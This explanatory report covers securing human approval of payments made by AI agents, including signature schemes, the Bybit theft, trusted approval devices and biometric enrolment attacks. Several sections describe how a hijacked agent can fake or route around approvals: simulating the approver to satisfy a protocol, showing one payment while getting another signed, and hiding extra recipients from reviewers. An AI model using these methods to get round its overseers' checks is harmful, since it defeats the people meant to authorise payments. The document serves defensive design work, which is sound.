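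Suppose a manager using autonomous mode signs a mandate to buy parts from any of three named suppliers, for up to $15,000, by Friday. The mandate contains the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use it. The agent chooses the $12,000 order and signs it. Merchants and payment companies receive both signatures and check the purchase against the constraints that apply to it.

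The manager's signature would also be valid for a $14,900 order from either of the other two suppliers, so a hijacked agent can choose that order without breaking any signature. Because the manager has approved a range of payments, security depends on how narrow that range is and who controls the agent's key. Reusing the mandate adds a further risk, which a budget limits. A firm that wants two people to judge each payment of $10,000 or more should use direct mode for those payments. AP2 describes approval by a single user, so the firm's own gate would have to collect the second signature.

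Even direct mode does not always use the user's own key. AP2 lets a verifier accept either the user's own credential or a signature from a company on a list of trusted agent providers. In the second case, the evidence is the company's assurance that the user approved. Schrock's format ranks approvals that an operator signs for a person as the weakest class and discourages their use in new systems.

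Kodathala and colleagues tried to change the amount, the payee and the currency in tests of AP2's version 0.2 reference code, and its constraint checks rejected every attempt. The tests covered the code that compares a purchase with a mandate, which works only if each merchant and payment company runs it.

### Separate signatures, multi-signature wallets and threshold signatures

A two-of-five rule needs a way to combine two people's approvals. Each signer can sign separately, and the gate counts the signatures. With a multi-signature wallet, a blockchain network counts them instead and enforces the wallet's list of keys and its quorum. In a threshold signature scheme, the signers themselves each hold a share of a split key.

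| | Separate signatures | Multi-signature wallet | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of who approved | Shows which enrolled keys signed | Usually shows which of the wallet's keys signed | Usually shows only that enough shares took part |
| What enforces the quorum | The gate or the bank | The blockchain network | The key itself, which no single share can use |
| When a signer leaves | The firm ends that person's key entry | The remaining signers replace the key, or move the money to a new wallet | The remaining signers create new shares, or move the money to a new key |

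Separate signatures give the best evidence of who approved a payment. In Schrock's format, each of the five eligible people gets an individual request with the same payment hash and attempt number. Two valid signatures are enough, and the three unsigned requests do not count against the payment. The component that checks the approvals must get the list of eligible people from the firm's policy, because if it accepted a list that arrived with the approvals, the sender could choose the approvers. Refusals are also signed, and a single refusal ends the attempt.

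These signatures identify keys, and Schrock's format relies on the firm's directory to connect each key to a person.

Collecting separate signatures does not guarantee that each one is tied to a single payment. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a token that records a person's authorization for an agent's task. For joint approval, a second person issues another token that points to the first, without a threshold scheme. But the token records the task as free text and lasts 24 hours by default. It is valid throughout one session, so the gate would still need its own record to stop a second $12,000 payment. Two such tokens are good evidence that two people authorized a task, but they do not show that both approved the same amount to the same account.

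Threshold signatures protect the money well because the full private key never has to exist in one place. The bank or network also has to check only one signature. But that signature usually looks the same whichever two signers took part. The firm's systems can log who signed, but an outsider has to trust the log. A firm that wants both a protected key and evidence of who approved the payment can combine separate approvals with a split key, as in the two-officer wallet that Tacl and colleagues describe.

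An employee's departure is simplest to handle with separate signatures. The firm closes the employee's entry in its directory, and later requests to that key fail. Earlier approvals remain valid as records because Schrock's format checks a signature against the key entry in force when the gate issued the request. But if an employee approves the $12,000 payment at 10:00 and is dismissed at 10:05, the signature will still pass an offline check at 10:10, so the gate must check the current directory before it pays.

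With threshold signatures, issuing new shares does not destroy the old ones. The private key stays the same, so under a two-of-five scheme, two former employees who kept copies of their old shares could still sign together. If the firm cannot be sure that the old shares are gone, it should create a new key and move the money to it. A multi-signature wallet avoids this problem if the network lets the owners remove a key from the list of approved keys, because a removed key stops counting at once. Some wallets don't allow changes to the list after they are created, so their owners have to move the money to a new wallet instead.

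### When the wallet's signature covers less than the approval

Two employees may approve every detail of a payment, but the wallet then makes its own signature to move the money. If the wallet's signature covers fewer details, their approval is no longer bound to the payment. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap for agents that pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency.

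In the usual x402 payment, the wallet signs an authorization that lists the payer, payee, amount, period of validity and a random one-time number. A facilitator, a company that submits payments to the blockchain, then sends the signed authorization to the token's contract, the program that moves the tokens. The contract checks only those fields and has no information about the invoice or which facilitator the parties chose.

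You et al. compared 12 ways of authorizing a payment. They predicted from the published rules which of nine properties each method's signature would protect, including the payee, the amount, the order, the expiry and the party allowed to submit the payment. They then tested the predictions on local copies of contract code from Base, Coinbase's blockchain network. They ran 106 of the 108 combinations of method and property with 300 randomly generated mandates each, and all 31,800 trials matched the predictions. The 300 results within each combination were identical, so the evidence amounts to 106 separate checks of the code.

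For the usual x402 payment, every attempt to change the payee, increase the amount, collect twice or collect late failed. However, another party could submit the payment in all 300 trials. If the merchant checked only the payee and amount, a payment for one order could also pass as payment for another at the same price in all 300. Other methods protected less. A standard token allowance let a named party draw up to a set sum and send the money to any account, so a signed allowance of $12,000 is no evidence that anyone approved the parts supplier.

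You et al. also examined real payments in 60 short samples of activity on Base, taken between May and November 2026. The samples contained 26,653 completed authorizations for USD Coin, a dollar stablecoin. Of these, 98.7% used a method that let anyone holding the signature submit the payment. Registered x402 facilitators submitted nearly all of those that the researchers could decode.

The 98.7% figure measures exposure, and You and colleagues did not observe any misuse. Someone who obtained one of these signatures could not redirect the money, because the payee and amount were fixed. They could submit the payment before the chosen facilitator did, so that the merchant saw a failed payment for an order the customer had paid for. They could also hold the payment back and submit it later. The median authorization had about five minutes left before expiry when used, though 0.6% had more than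 30 days. Most of the payments were tiny, with a median of about half a cent, but the contract applies the same rules to a $12,000 payment.

Confusion between orders may matter more to a firm. In a subset of 2,674 authorizations, 40.1% overlapped in time with another that had the same payer, payee and amount. A merchant can tell these authorizations apart by recording which one-time number belongs to which order, but not by checking only the payee and amount.

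In the first part of the proposed two-part repair, the wallet replaces the random one-time number with a hash of the purchase terms. The merchant can recompute the hash from its own quote and reject a payment that belongs to another order. This change alone reduced successful order swaps from 300 to none, without changing the token. The one-time number is 32 bytes long, the same length as a SHA-256 hash, so a firm's gate could supply a hash that covers the invoice and the approval attempt. The supplier would need the same details to check the hash.

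The second part restricts who can submit the payment. USD Coin already has a form of authorization that only the payee can submit, but merchants usually leave submission to a facilitator. You et al. therefore wrote a small contract, MandateLock, that acts as the payee. It checks the terms, the time and the facilitator, then forwards the exact amount to the merchant in the same transaction. In their tests, it rejected all 10,800 modified mandates. It used 25% more gas, the network's measure of computing work, than a payment that only the merchant could submit. This added $0.00018, which is noticeable on a half-cent purchase but negligible on a $12,000 one. The drawback is that the wallet's approval screen shows MandateLock's address instead of the merchant's.

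You et al. proved that such a contract enforces the signed terms, but the proof assumes that the software preparing the signature is honest. The proof also applies only to payers with an ordinary account controlled by one key. It does not cover a multi-signature wallet that runs as a contract, because that wallet's security also depends on its own code. A payer using a threshold signature is closer to the proven case, since their account appears on the network as an ordinary one with a single key. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol already combines both parts of the repair and adds refunds, but it accounted for only 0.5% of the sampled payments.

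### Approvals kept for years

An auditor may need to verify the $12,000 approval long after the supplier is paid. Schrock's record contains the signatures and proof that the keys were in the firm's directory. The auditor can use these to confirm, without access to the gate, that the approval was valid when the payment went through, as long as the signature scheme is still secure.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed on 3 December that the discovery affects algorithms in current use. The companies' statement names no algorithms, so a firm that keeps approval records for years cannot assume that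 today's signatures will remain good evidence. The firm should plan to renew them under the post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

To renew a record, the firm checks the old signatures and then has a trusted party sign and date the whole record under the new scheme. The firm must do this before anyone can forge the old signatures. Once forgery is possible, a forged approval dated 2026 would pass the same check as a genuine one, unless independent evidence showed which existed at the time.

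## The device and screen on which a person approves

A signature can tie an approval to one payment, but the signer learns about that payment from a screen. Suppose an employee means to approve $12,000 for the parts supplier's invoice 7731. If the agent controls the employee's computer, it can display that payment while requesting a signature on one that sends $12,000 to a thief. The employee signs with the right key, and the signature passes the gate's checks because it matches the payment the gate is about to make.

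The agent can answer the approval request itself, without the employee, if the gate emails a code to an inbox the agent can read or accepts a "yes" in a chat window the agent can write to. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that hijacked agents running on many current models can get past approval steps without a person.

Security researchers call the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the screen must show the signer exactly what the signature will cover. They were already studying the problem in the 1990s with smart cards, which could sign securely but had no screen, so their owners had to trust whatever the terminal displayed. The usual remedy is a trusted device, one outside the agent's control, on which a person reads and approves a payment.

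### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Their approval gave away control of one account, and thieves took about $1.5 billion from it. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The attackers were people, but a hijacked agent that controls a signer's screen could use the same method.

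Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet from a company called Safe, and three people had to sign each transaction. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers tricked a Safe developer and took over the developer's computer. From there they added malicious code to the web page on which Safe's customers review and sign transactions. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the code did:

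1. It checked whether the transaction came from Bybit. For other customers, the page worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the real transfer and put a different operation in its place.
3. It sent the false operation to the signer's wallet for signature.
4. After the signature, it restored the details of the real transfer, so the next signer would also see a routine request.

A Safe wallet stores the address of a separate program that contains its rules. The false operation moved no money, but it replaced that address with one for a program the attackers had written, which let them withdraw everything without further signatures. The malicious code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the attack, but investigators found it in saved browser files, as Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

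Bybit did have a second screen, because its chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed with a Ledger hardware wallet, a small device that holds cryptocurrency keys and has its own display. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said in a livestream that he was the last to sign and had not checked the transaction data on the Ledger before signing.

Checking the wallet's screen might not have exposed the false Bybit transaction. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and false transactions could have looked on a wallet's screen, and both were mostly long strings of characters. The most important difference was the operation type, which was 0 in the real transaction and 1 in the false one. Even an expert might have accepted the 1, because Bybit had made a genuine transaction of that type in January. The attackers had also named their function "transfer", so the data resembled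 an ordinary payment. Some hardware wallets cannot decode this kind of message, so their owners have to sign without seeing its contents.

Zhou's Ledger was good at protecting a key, but a secure screen is little use if the signer cannot understand what it shows. Bybit needed a screen that showed the transaction's recipient, amount and effect in plain words. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, able only to make transfers, could have shown these details. That wallet also could not have carried out the attackers' operation.

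They also suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with fixed rules. The service would have to act before the last signature, or hold one of the required keys, because anyone with three valid signatures could send the transaction to the network. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes such a design, in which independent signing systems decode the exact data before they sign, and an operation that replaces a wallet's program must go through a separate approval process.

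Safe has since fixed a simpler fault. Rivas and colleagues infer that its server had accepted a signature that did not match the transaction stored with it, and they confirmed that the current version rejects such a mismatch. Most of the stolen money has not been recovered. Bybit has recovered about $48.4 million, and exchanges and other firms have frozen another $30.5 million, according to a company statement carried by the news agency AAP.

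Four months before the Bybit theft, attackers used the same trick to steal about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender. They had taken over several developers' computers. CertiK reports that neither manual checks of the screen nor simulations of the transaction revealed the change.

### When every message passes through the agent

In many approval steps, the employee reads the request, answers it and connects to the payment service on the same computer that the agent uses. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that no protocol can make this arrangement secure.

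Their model has three parties. *H* is the human, *P* is the platform (the computer the agent controls) and *S* is the service that checks approvals and acts on them. *H* and *S* can communicate only through *P*, and they start with no shared secret. During enrolment, the service obtains a key *vk* for checking approvals. Later, it obtains a proof *π* that the human approved a message *m*, such as a payment. A secure protocol needs two properties:

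- **Completeness.** If the human approves *m* and nobody interferes, the service accepts the proof.
- **Approval-binding.** If Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) = 1, meaning that the service's check accepts the proof, then the human saw a request for *m* and approved it.

The theorem states that when all communication passes through *P*, a complete protocol cannot be approval-binding.

In the proof, an agent runs its own copy of the procedure the human would follow. Whenever the service sends something for the human, the agent gives it to the copy and returns the copy's answer. The agent enrols the copy, asks to pay $12,000 to a thief and has the copy approve, all without the real employee seeing a request. The service receives exactly the messages it would have received from a willing human. Because the protocol is complete, the service has to accept them.

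Stronger encryption does not help, because the argument applies to every protocol. A firm could give the employee a secret before the agent arrives, but a password or a printed list of one-time codes would not stop the agent. It can record the password the first time the employee types it. With the codes, it can display the parts supplier's payment, wait for the employee to type a code and submit that code with a different payment.

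### What a trusted device has to provide

Adding a trusted device *T* repairs the problem only if the agent can impersonate neither the person to the device nor the device to the service. Breckenridge and colleagues showed that this requires two conditions:

1. The device can show the person something the agent cannot read, or the person can send the device something the agent cannot forge.
2. The device can send the service something the agent cannot forge, or the service can send the device something the agent cannot read.

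To write this in symbols, they give each one-way channel a label. On a confidential channel (conf), the agent cannot read messages but can insert its own. On an authentic channel (auth), it can read messages but cannot alter or insert any. A secure channel (sec) is both confidential and authentic. If ℓ(*T*→*H*) is the label of the channel from the device to the human, a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these hold:

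- ℓ(*T*→*H*) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(*H*→*T*) ∈ {auth, sec}
- ℓ(*S*→*T*) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(*T*→*S*) ∈ {auth, sec}

The proof that both conditions are necessary also uses copies. If the first condition fails, the agent can read everything the device shows the person and forge every reply, so a copy of the person can approve payments on the real device. If the second fails, the agent can run a copy of the device, and the service will enrol a key that the agent created.

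To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Breckenridge and colleagues built a protocol for each case. In each, the device holds a private key and signs only what the person has approved. If the agent cannot forge the person's input, the person enters or confirms the payment on the device. If the agent cannot read the device's screen, the device displays the payment with a fresh random code, and the person types both into the computer. The device signs only if the payment and code match its own record. To get a different payment approved, the agent would need a code it has never seen.

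Enrolment also has two versions. In one, the device sends its public key over a channel on which the agent cannot forge messages. In the other, the service sends the device a temporary secret key over a private channel, and the device uses that key to sign its public key. Either version of enrolment works with either version of approval, which completes the proof.

In the model, nobody can guess a random code. An agent has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code at each attempt, so a real device needs longer codes or a limit on attempts. The agent can also block messages on every channel, so the theorem rules out false approvals but doesn't guarantee that genuine ones get through.

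A button alone does not satisfy the first condition, because pressing it shows that the person agreed but not which payment they agreed to. If the device also has a screen that the agent cannot imitate or cover, the person can see the payment the device is about to sign, and pressing the button approves that payment.

### Attested keys and the strong guarantee

The second condition is hard to check at enrolment because the service cannot tell from a public key alone whether it came from an employee's device or from the agent. Key attestation solves this. The device sends the key with a certificate, traceable to the maker of the device or its operating system, which shows that genuine hardware created the key. The certificate can also list rules for using the key, such as requiring a fingerprint check before each signature. It identifies the device but not its owner, so the firm still has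 to enrol the right person.

The service also needs to know whether the private key can leave the device. Many cryptocurrency wallets let their owners copy the key as a list of words for backup, and an employee who is tired of approval requests could give those words to the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues call a key *encumbered* if its owner has no way to let the agent act as the device. A key that cannot be exported is still not encumbered if the owner can register a second device for the agent.

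Because of these differences, the guarantee has a weak and a strong form. The weak form lets the service rely on an approval if the person is honest and does not try to hand approving over to the agent, while the strong form holds even if the person does try.

A firm should want the strong form even if it trusts its staff, because honest employees might delegate a tedious approval to an agent without feeling that they are committing fraud. The strong form also settles some disputes, since an employee who approved a false payment cannot later claim that the agent did it alone. The strong form does not stop a dishonest employee from knowingly approving a false payment.

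### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these tests to methods already in use. They gave a method credit only for properties that the service can verify.

| Method | Guarantee | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or email | None | An agent with access to the messages can read and enter the code |
| Authenticator app that generates six-digit codes | None | The app never shows the payment, and an agent can copy its secret from the set-up screen |
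| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | None | The service gets no proof that the key belongs to a genuine app |
| World's identity app | None | The app's proof does not cover the text it displays, and software can imitate a tap |
| Security key without a screen | None | The computer decides which payment the person sees |
| Bank card reader with a keypad | Weak | An honest person can check the payment, but a person could also give the agent the use of the card and PIN |
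| Wultra Talisman, a token with a screen and keypad | Strong | The screen is secure, and the key is attested and cannot be exported |
| Ledger hardware wallet running the Countersign app | Strong | A secure chip protects the key, the screen and the buttons |
| Phone running the Countersign app | Strong on Android; on an iPhone, only if the operating system is intact | Secure hardware protects the key, and the operating system protects the screen |

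A security key protects its private key very well and requires a physical touch, but an employee can still approve the wrong payment because the description comes from the computer. Passkeys have a similar limitation. Kodathala and colleagues, whose gateway uses passkeys on phones, note that the signing component does not display what it is signing, so the approver has to rely on the approval page.

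The bank card reader, a much older technology, does better. The person enters the payment details on the reader's own keypad, and the card calculates a code from them. If the agent changes the payee, the code no longer matches the payment. The reader reaches only the weak form because an employee could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN.

A service that uses the push-approval app Duo could get the strong guarantee on Android if it trusts Duo to check the phone and report honestly. But the service cannot verify those checks itself and has no proof to show an outsider. During set-up, an agent that can read the activation code on the computer's screen can also enrol its own key.

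A Ledger wallet qualifies only with an app written for the purpose, because none of the apps that Ledger supplies gives the service the proof it needs. Zhou's device, as Bybit was using it, would not have qualified.

The same reasoning applies to the trusted surface that AP2 requires for direct approval. Although the surface runs fixed code, an agent that takes over the phone or computer may be able to cover the screen or press the buttons.

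### How Countersign works

Because so few devices qualified, Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign, an open-source prototype for Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets. On Android, an approval takes four steps:

1. At enrolment, the phone creates a private key in secure hardware that cannot export it. Using certificates from Google, the service confirms that the genuine Countersign app created the key and that every use requires a fingerprint or similar check.
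2. When a payment needs approval, the app displays the exact text it will sign. It blocks other apps from drawing over the request and confirms that nothing covers its window.
3. The employee touches the fingerprint sensor. The sensor reports directly to the secure hardware, so the agent cannot imitate the touch with software, and the hardware signs the text.
4. The service checks the signature, along with a fresh statement from Google that the app and the operating system are unmodified.

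The weak point is the link between the second and third steps. The secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched but not what was on the screen, so the service has to rely on the operating system to connect the two. Android used to offer a better method, Protected Confirmation, in which the secure hardware, rather than the operating system, displayed the request and signed a hash of the text. Android dropped it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

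A Ledger wallet avoids this weakness because its secure chip controls what appears on the screen. An iPhone gives the service less evidence than an Android phone because the service cannot tell whether someone has jailbroken it, and Apple's attestation happens only once, at enrolment.

Countersign has no backup for its keys, because an employee could give a backup to the agent. Someone who loses a phone has to enrol again. That would be a serious nuisance for a single approver, but in a two-of-five group the other four can keep approving payments in the meantime.

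The prototype is small, with about 1,000 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app. Breckenridge and colleagues ran the whole process on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex. This is good evidence that a firm could build such a gate with devices its employees already own.

Breckenridge and colleagues did not test whether people read the requests, understood them or approved them automatically, so their work is not evidence that the employees would make good decisions. They also assumed that the service carries out exactly what the person approved. Bybit's wallet had no such service between the signers and the blockchain, and its program could not have checked a Countersign approval. To use Countersign, Bybit would have needed another system to verify the approvals and build each transaction from the approved text.

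### What a trustworthy display changed

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much a truthful display improves decisions. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, and each judged the same requests under three conditions. In the first, the model read only the agent's description of its planned action. In the second, it read a card that the gateway produced from the action, with the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The third used the same card without the explanation.

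In one test, the user asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent added a hidden copy to an outsider and did not mention it. All 15 models approved the email when they read the description, but all 15 refused when they read the card, which listed both recipients.

The full experiment used 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The models caught 30% of the attacks with only the agent's description and 98% with the card. Every model did better with the card, and the weakest rose from 13% to 90%.

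The agent's description was least useful when it left out the only sign of the attack. The models caught none of the extra recipients, false descriptions or hidden text when they had only that description, but caught all of them from the card. They caught 96% of lookalike web addresses without the card, because the agent's description repeated the suspicious address. Detection from the card was lowest, at 88%, when the agent replaced a value with another plausible one. A signer can see on a truthful screen that the payment is $12,400, but needs the invoice to know that it should have been $12,000.

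With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, up from none with the description. Their stated reason for 88 of these 103 refusals was that the card showed dummy text, such as "<report placeholder>", from the test emails and files. This was a reasonable objection to a flaw in the test materials, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw cannot explain why the models caught more attacks with the card, because they would still have caught 92% if every refusal that mentioned the dummy text counted as a miss.

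Kodathala and colleagues also ran simulated approvers, which are programs that follow fixed rules. When the agent lied about its action, 54% of attacks got past an approver that saw only the description, while 3% got past one that compared the card with the user's task. Another approver had the card but believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, and 54% of attacks also got past it. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

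The language models were less easily misled, and removing the explanation made almost no difference to their decisions. People might behave like either group. A firm that follows AWS's advice to show reviewers the agent's reasoning should therefore keep that reasoning collapsed by default and label it as untrusted.

A card can also mislead by leaving out details. With a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked differences, 20% of attacks succeeded when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it was shown in full. The payee and amount are the two details covered by the European rule on dynamic linking.

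### Payments that look the same on screen

Even an approval card generated by trusted code can make two different payments look the same. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in a sample card published with AP2. The card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signed mandate uses a separate identifier for the payee. Two merchants could therefore choose the same name and look identical to the person approving the payment, even though the signature would be valid for only one of them.

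They found a more serious case in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. It lets a server ask the user a question through a form whose text the server writes. In their test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced exactly the same request, and both went through after the user accepted. The protocol's specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode, so a firm should not use these forms to approve payments.

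Attackers can also hide details with blank characters. In one example, the agent placed a harmful command after 3,000 of them, which pushed it off the visible part of the screen. The gateway replaced the blanks with a short marker that gave their number, and flagged the command as a risk.

Other rules in the gateway's design would suit any payment screen. The gateway lists every recipient in the title, warns if a recipient is new and keeps labels chosen by the agent separate from its own labels. For the parts supplier, the card should show the full account number and whether it matches the one on file, since a familiar name is weak evidence that the account is the right one.

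### Whether a second device helps

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable gain from moving the approval to a separate phone. They compared their phone-based gateway with a version that showed the same trustworthy card on the agent's own computer. The two gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver. The three differences came from an "allow similar" option that only the phone version offered.

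The experiments hijacked the agent but never the computer's display, so the card on the computer was always accurate, and they could hardly have found a benefit from a second device. At Bybit, by contrast, the attackers changed the page on which the signers read the transaction. The theorem of Breckenridge and colleagues also assumes that the agent controls the whole computer. The case for a second device therefore depends on how likely the agent, or someone using it, is to take over the computer's screen.

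Kodathala and colleagues tested only language models, so a firm cannot assume that its employees would match the 98% score. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) studied people who use cryptocurrency wallets and found that they misunderstood the raw data on existing signing screens and were sometimes overconfident. This supports the lesson from Bybit that a screen has to be readable as well as truthful.

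A firm should decide whether to buy separate devices based on where the agent runs. If the agent runs on a remote server and cannot reach the laptops on which employees approve payments, each laptop can act as the trusted device, provided the gate can recognise the laptop's key. If the agent runs on the employee's laptop, with access to the browser and email, the employee should approve large payments on a phone or hardware wallet that the agent does not control.

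## Impersonating a permitted signer

A trusted device that displays payments accurately gives no protection if it belongs to an attacker. Suppose an attacker persuades the firm to register a new phone under the finance manager's name. The attacker can then use that phone to approve a payment to their own account. The signature will be valid because the firm's list of permitted signers wrongly links the attacker's key to the manager.

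### From enrolment to removal

An entry on the list can be wrong from the start or become wrong later.

| Stage | What links the key to the person | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Identity documents, a face comparison, or a colleague who knows the employee | Someone else registers a key in the employee's name |
| Everyday signing | The registered device, plus a fingerprint, face or PIN | Someone else has the device and can unlock the key |
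| Replacing a lost device | A spare key, recovery codes or a new identity check | Someone else passes the recovery process |
| Leaving the firm | A staff record that triggers the key's removal | The key stays on the list |

A firm enrolling its own staff has an advantage over a bank enrolling strangers, because a manager can hand the device to someone they have worked with for years. But if the firm both hired an employee and enrols their key by video, it knows that person little better than a bank knows an online customer. Key attestation does not help here, because a thief can buy a genuine phone.

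In routine signing, the phone compares the fingerprint or face with a stored copy and unlocks the signing key if they match. The phone reports the match to the gate without identifying whose finger or face it was. Many phones let their owner register a second person's finger or use a PIN instead, so a finance manager's assistant who knows the PIN can sign as the manager. A remote attacker with a perfect fake of the manager's face still needs the manager's phone. Fake faces are more useful at enrolment and recovery, when the attacker supplies the device.

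### False matches and false rejections

A face check scores how similar a new image is to a stored one and accepts the person if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between images of different people that the system accepts. The false rejection rate, or false non-match rate, is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections.

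NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63-4, contain the current US rules. For biometric checks at login, NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group and recommends a false rejection rate below 5%. The check counts only when combined with a physical device. NIST does not allow voice matching, so a firm following the guidelines can't accept a familiar voice on the phone as a biometric check.

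The US Department of Homeland Security used 1,632 volunteers to test 16 systems that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals. Three systems wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users. The median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim, and only seven systems had acceptable rates against such impostors.

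A thief can choose which of the five signers to imitate, so the false match rate for similar people is more relevant. Shufti, one of the five best performers, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between similar people, or one in 5,000. That is twice the rate NIST allows at login. Matching software can be far more accurate under better conditions. Biometric Update reported on a separate NIST test of more than 350 algorithms, in which one from Iris ID ranked 112th in its best category. It rejected about 1.1% of genuine users at a false match rate of one in a million.

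Suppose an approval service runs a million face checks a year, and 100 of them involve impostors. If it only just meets NIST's figures, it wrongly rejects 49,995 genuine signers and correctly rejects almost all 100 impostors. The chance that a rejected person is an impostor is therefore:

(0.0001 × 0.9999) / (0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.002

Only about one rejection in 500 is an attack. Support staff will learn from experience that a rejected caller is almost certainly genuine, which makes them more likely to help an impostor get around the check.

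If all the impostors showed their own faces, the same service would wrongly accept one about once in 100 years. NIST recommends that fakes, such as a printed photo or a mask, succeed in fewer than 7% of test attempts. At 7%, seven of the 100 impostors would get through each year, 700 times as many. NIST also allows up to ten failed attempts in a row before the system must impose a delay. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, an attacker who had the signer's phone would succeed within ten attempts about half the time.

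### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes fed past it

Liveness testing checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. An active test requires the user to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive test only analyses the images. NIST requires some form of liveness testing for face recognition.

The same Homeland Security programme tested six active and 12 passive systems. Only one passive system, from Paravision, met the minimum standard for detecting fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. It accepted 1.7% of the fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three active systems met the standard, including one that stopped every fake but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Firms can therefore buy good liveness testing, but they can't assume that every product provides it.

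Those results are for presentation attacks, in which the attacker shows something to the camera. In an injection attack, as ASIS International explains, the attacker skips the camera and feeds an AI-generated identity straight into the verification tool. A system that looks for screen edges or mask texture may find neither, because no physical object was shown to a camera.

To catch an injection attack, the system has to check where the video came from as well as what it shows. NIST recommends checking the integrity of the camera and the device it is connected to. *Virtual camera detection* describes software that looks for signs of a fake camera in the technical data from each session. At a setting that missed one attack in ten, the software rejected few genuine users. It is a useful extra check, but a firm shouldn't approve someone as a signer based on it alone.

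A criminal group in Vietnam used face-spoofing software and manipulated victims' phone cameras to get into more than 1,000 bank accounts, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026). The banks' face checks failed to detect the false images.

A Spanish case is closer to enrolling a signer under a false identity. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that police arrested a man accused of trying 38 times to obtain digital certificates in the names of 30 people. Such certificates support legally recognised electronic signatures. The man allegedly changed his face during live video checks and used a lighting rig to imitate the security features of genuine documents. The scheme was exposed when the software briefly failed and the camera showed his real face.

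### Forged identity cards

A face check that works perfectly can still accept an impostor if the reference photo is false. In Hong Kong, a syndicate used deepfake technology to replace the portraits on identity cards reported lost by their owners. The altered cards passed online banks' face checks, and the syndicate opened 19 accounts, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ13*, a written reply to legislators in June 2026. The syndicate had made 23 applications, according to TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025). In another case, 30 of 44 attempts succeeded, the South China Morning Post reported. The banks had no official photo of each resident to compare with the card.

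The document check failed. Better face matching would not have helped, because the false portrait was supposed to match. Document checks also did badly in the US tests. According to Biometric Update, one system accepted 13.8% of false documents, while another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of false ones.

Hong Kong plans to detect altered identity cards by reading the card's chip with a phone and comparing the data with immigration records. This is much stronger evidence than a picture of the card, because changing the printed portrait does not change the government's record. Regulators planned to begin testing it in 2026 for remote account opening.

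A firm should give even less weight to an emailed scan and selfie. Criminals can buy a matching set for about $30, according to Liang's *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap 'Full Identity Packs' Undermine Biometric Security*, which reports research by the anti-money-laundering firm AMLTRIX. Verified cryptocurrency accounts sell for $200 to $400. AMLTRIX attributes the higher price to how often criminals fail live checks, so these checks still stop some attackers.

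### What NIST requires at high assurance

NIST rates the identity check and the login separately. An identity assurance level (IAL) describes how carefully an organisation established who someone is, and an authentication assurance level (AAL) describes how strongly a login proves control of a registered key or other credential. Both scales run from 1 to 3. If a firm checks identity poorly, it can issue a strong key to an impostor, who can then sign as the person they impersonated.

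NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* requires applicants at IAL3 to attend in person. An examiner supervises, either in the room or by video through a kiosk that the organisation controls. The organisation checks identity documents, compares the person with the strongest of them, and keeps a biometric sample such as a fingerprint or face image. An examiner in the room must also look for materials such as putty or glue on the part of the body being sampled. The person then receives or registers their first key on site. If they do this in a separate session, the organisation must first compare them with the stored sample.

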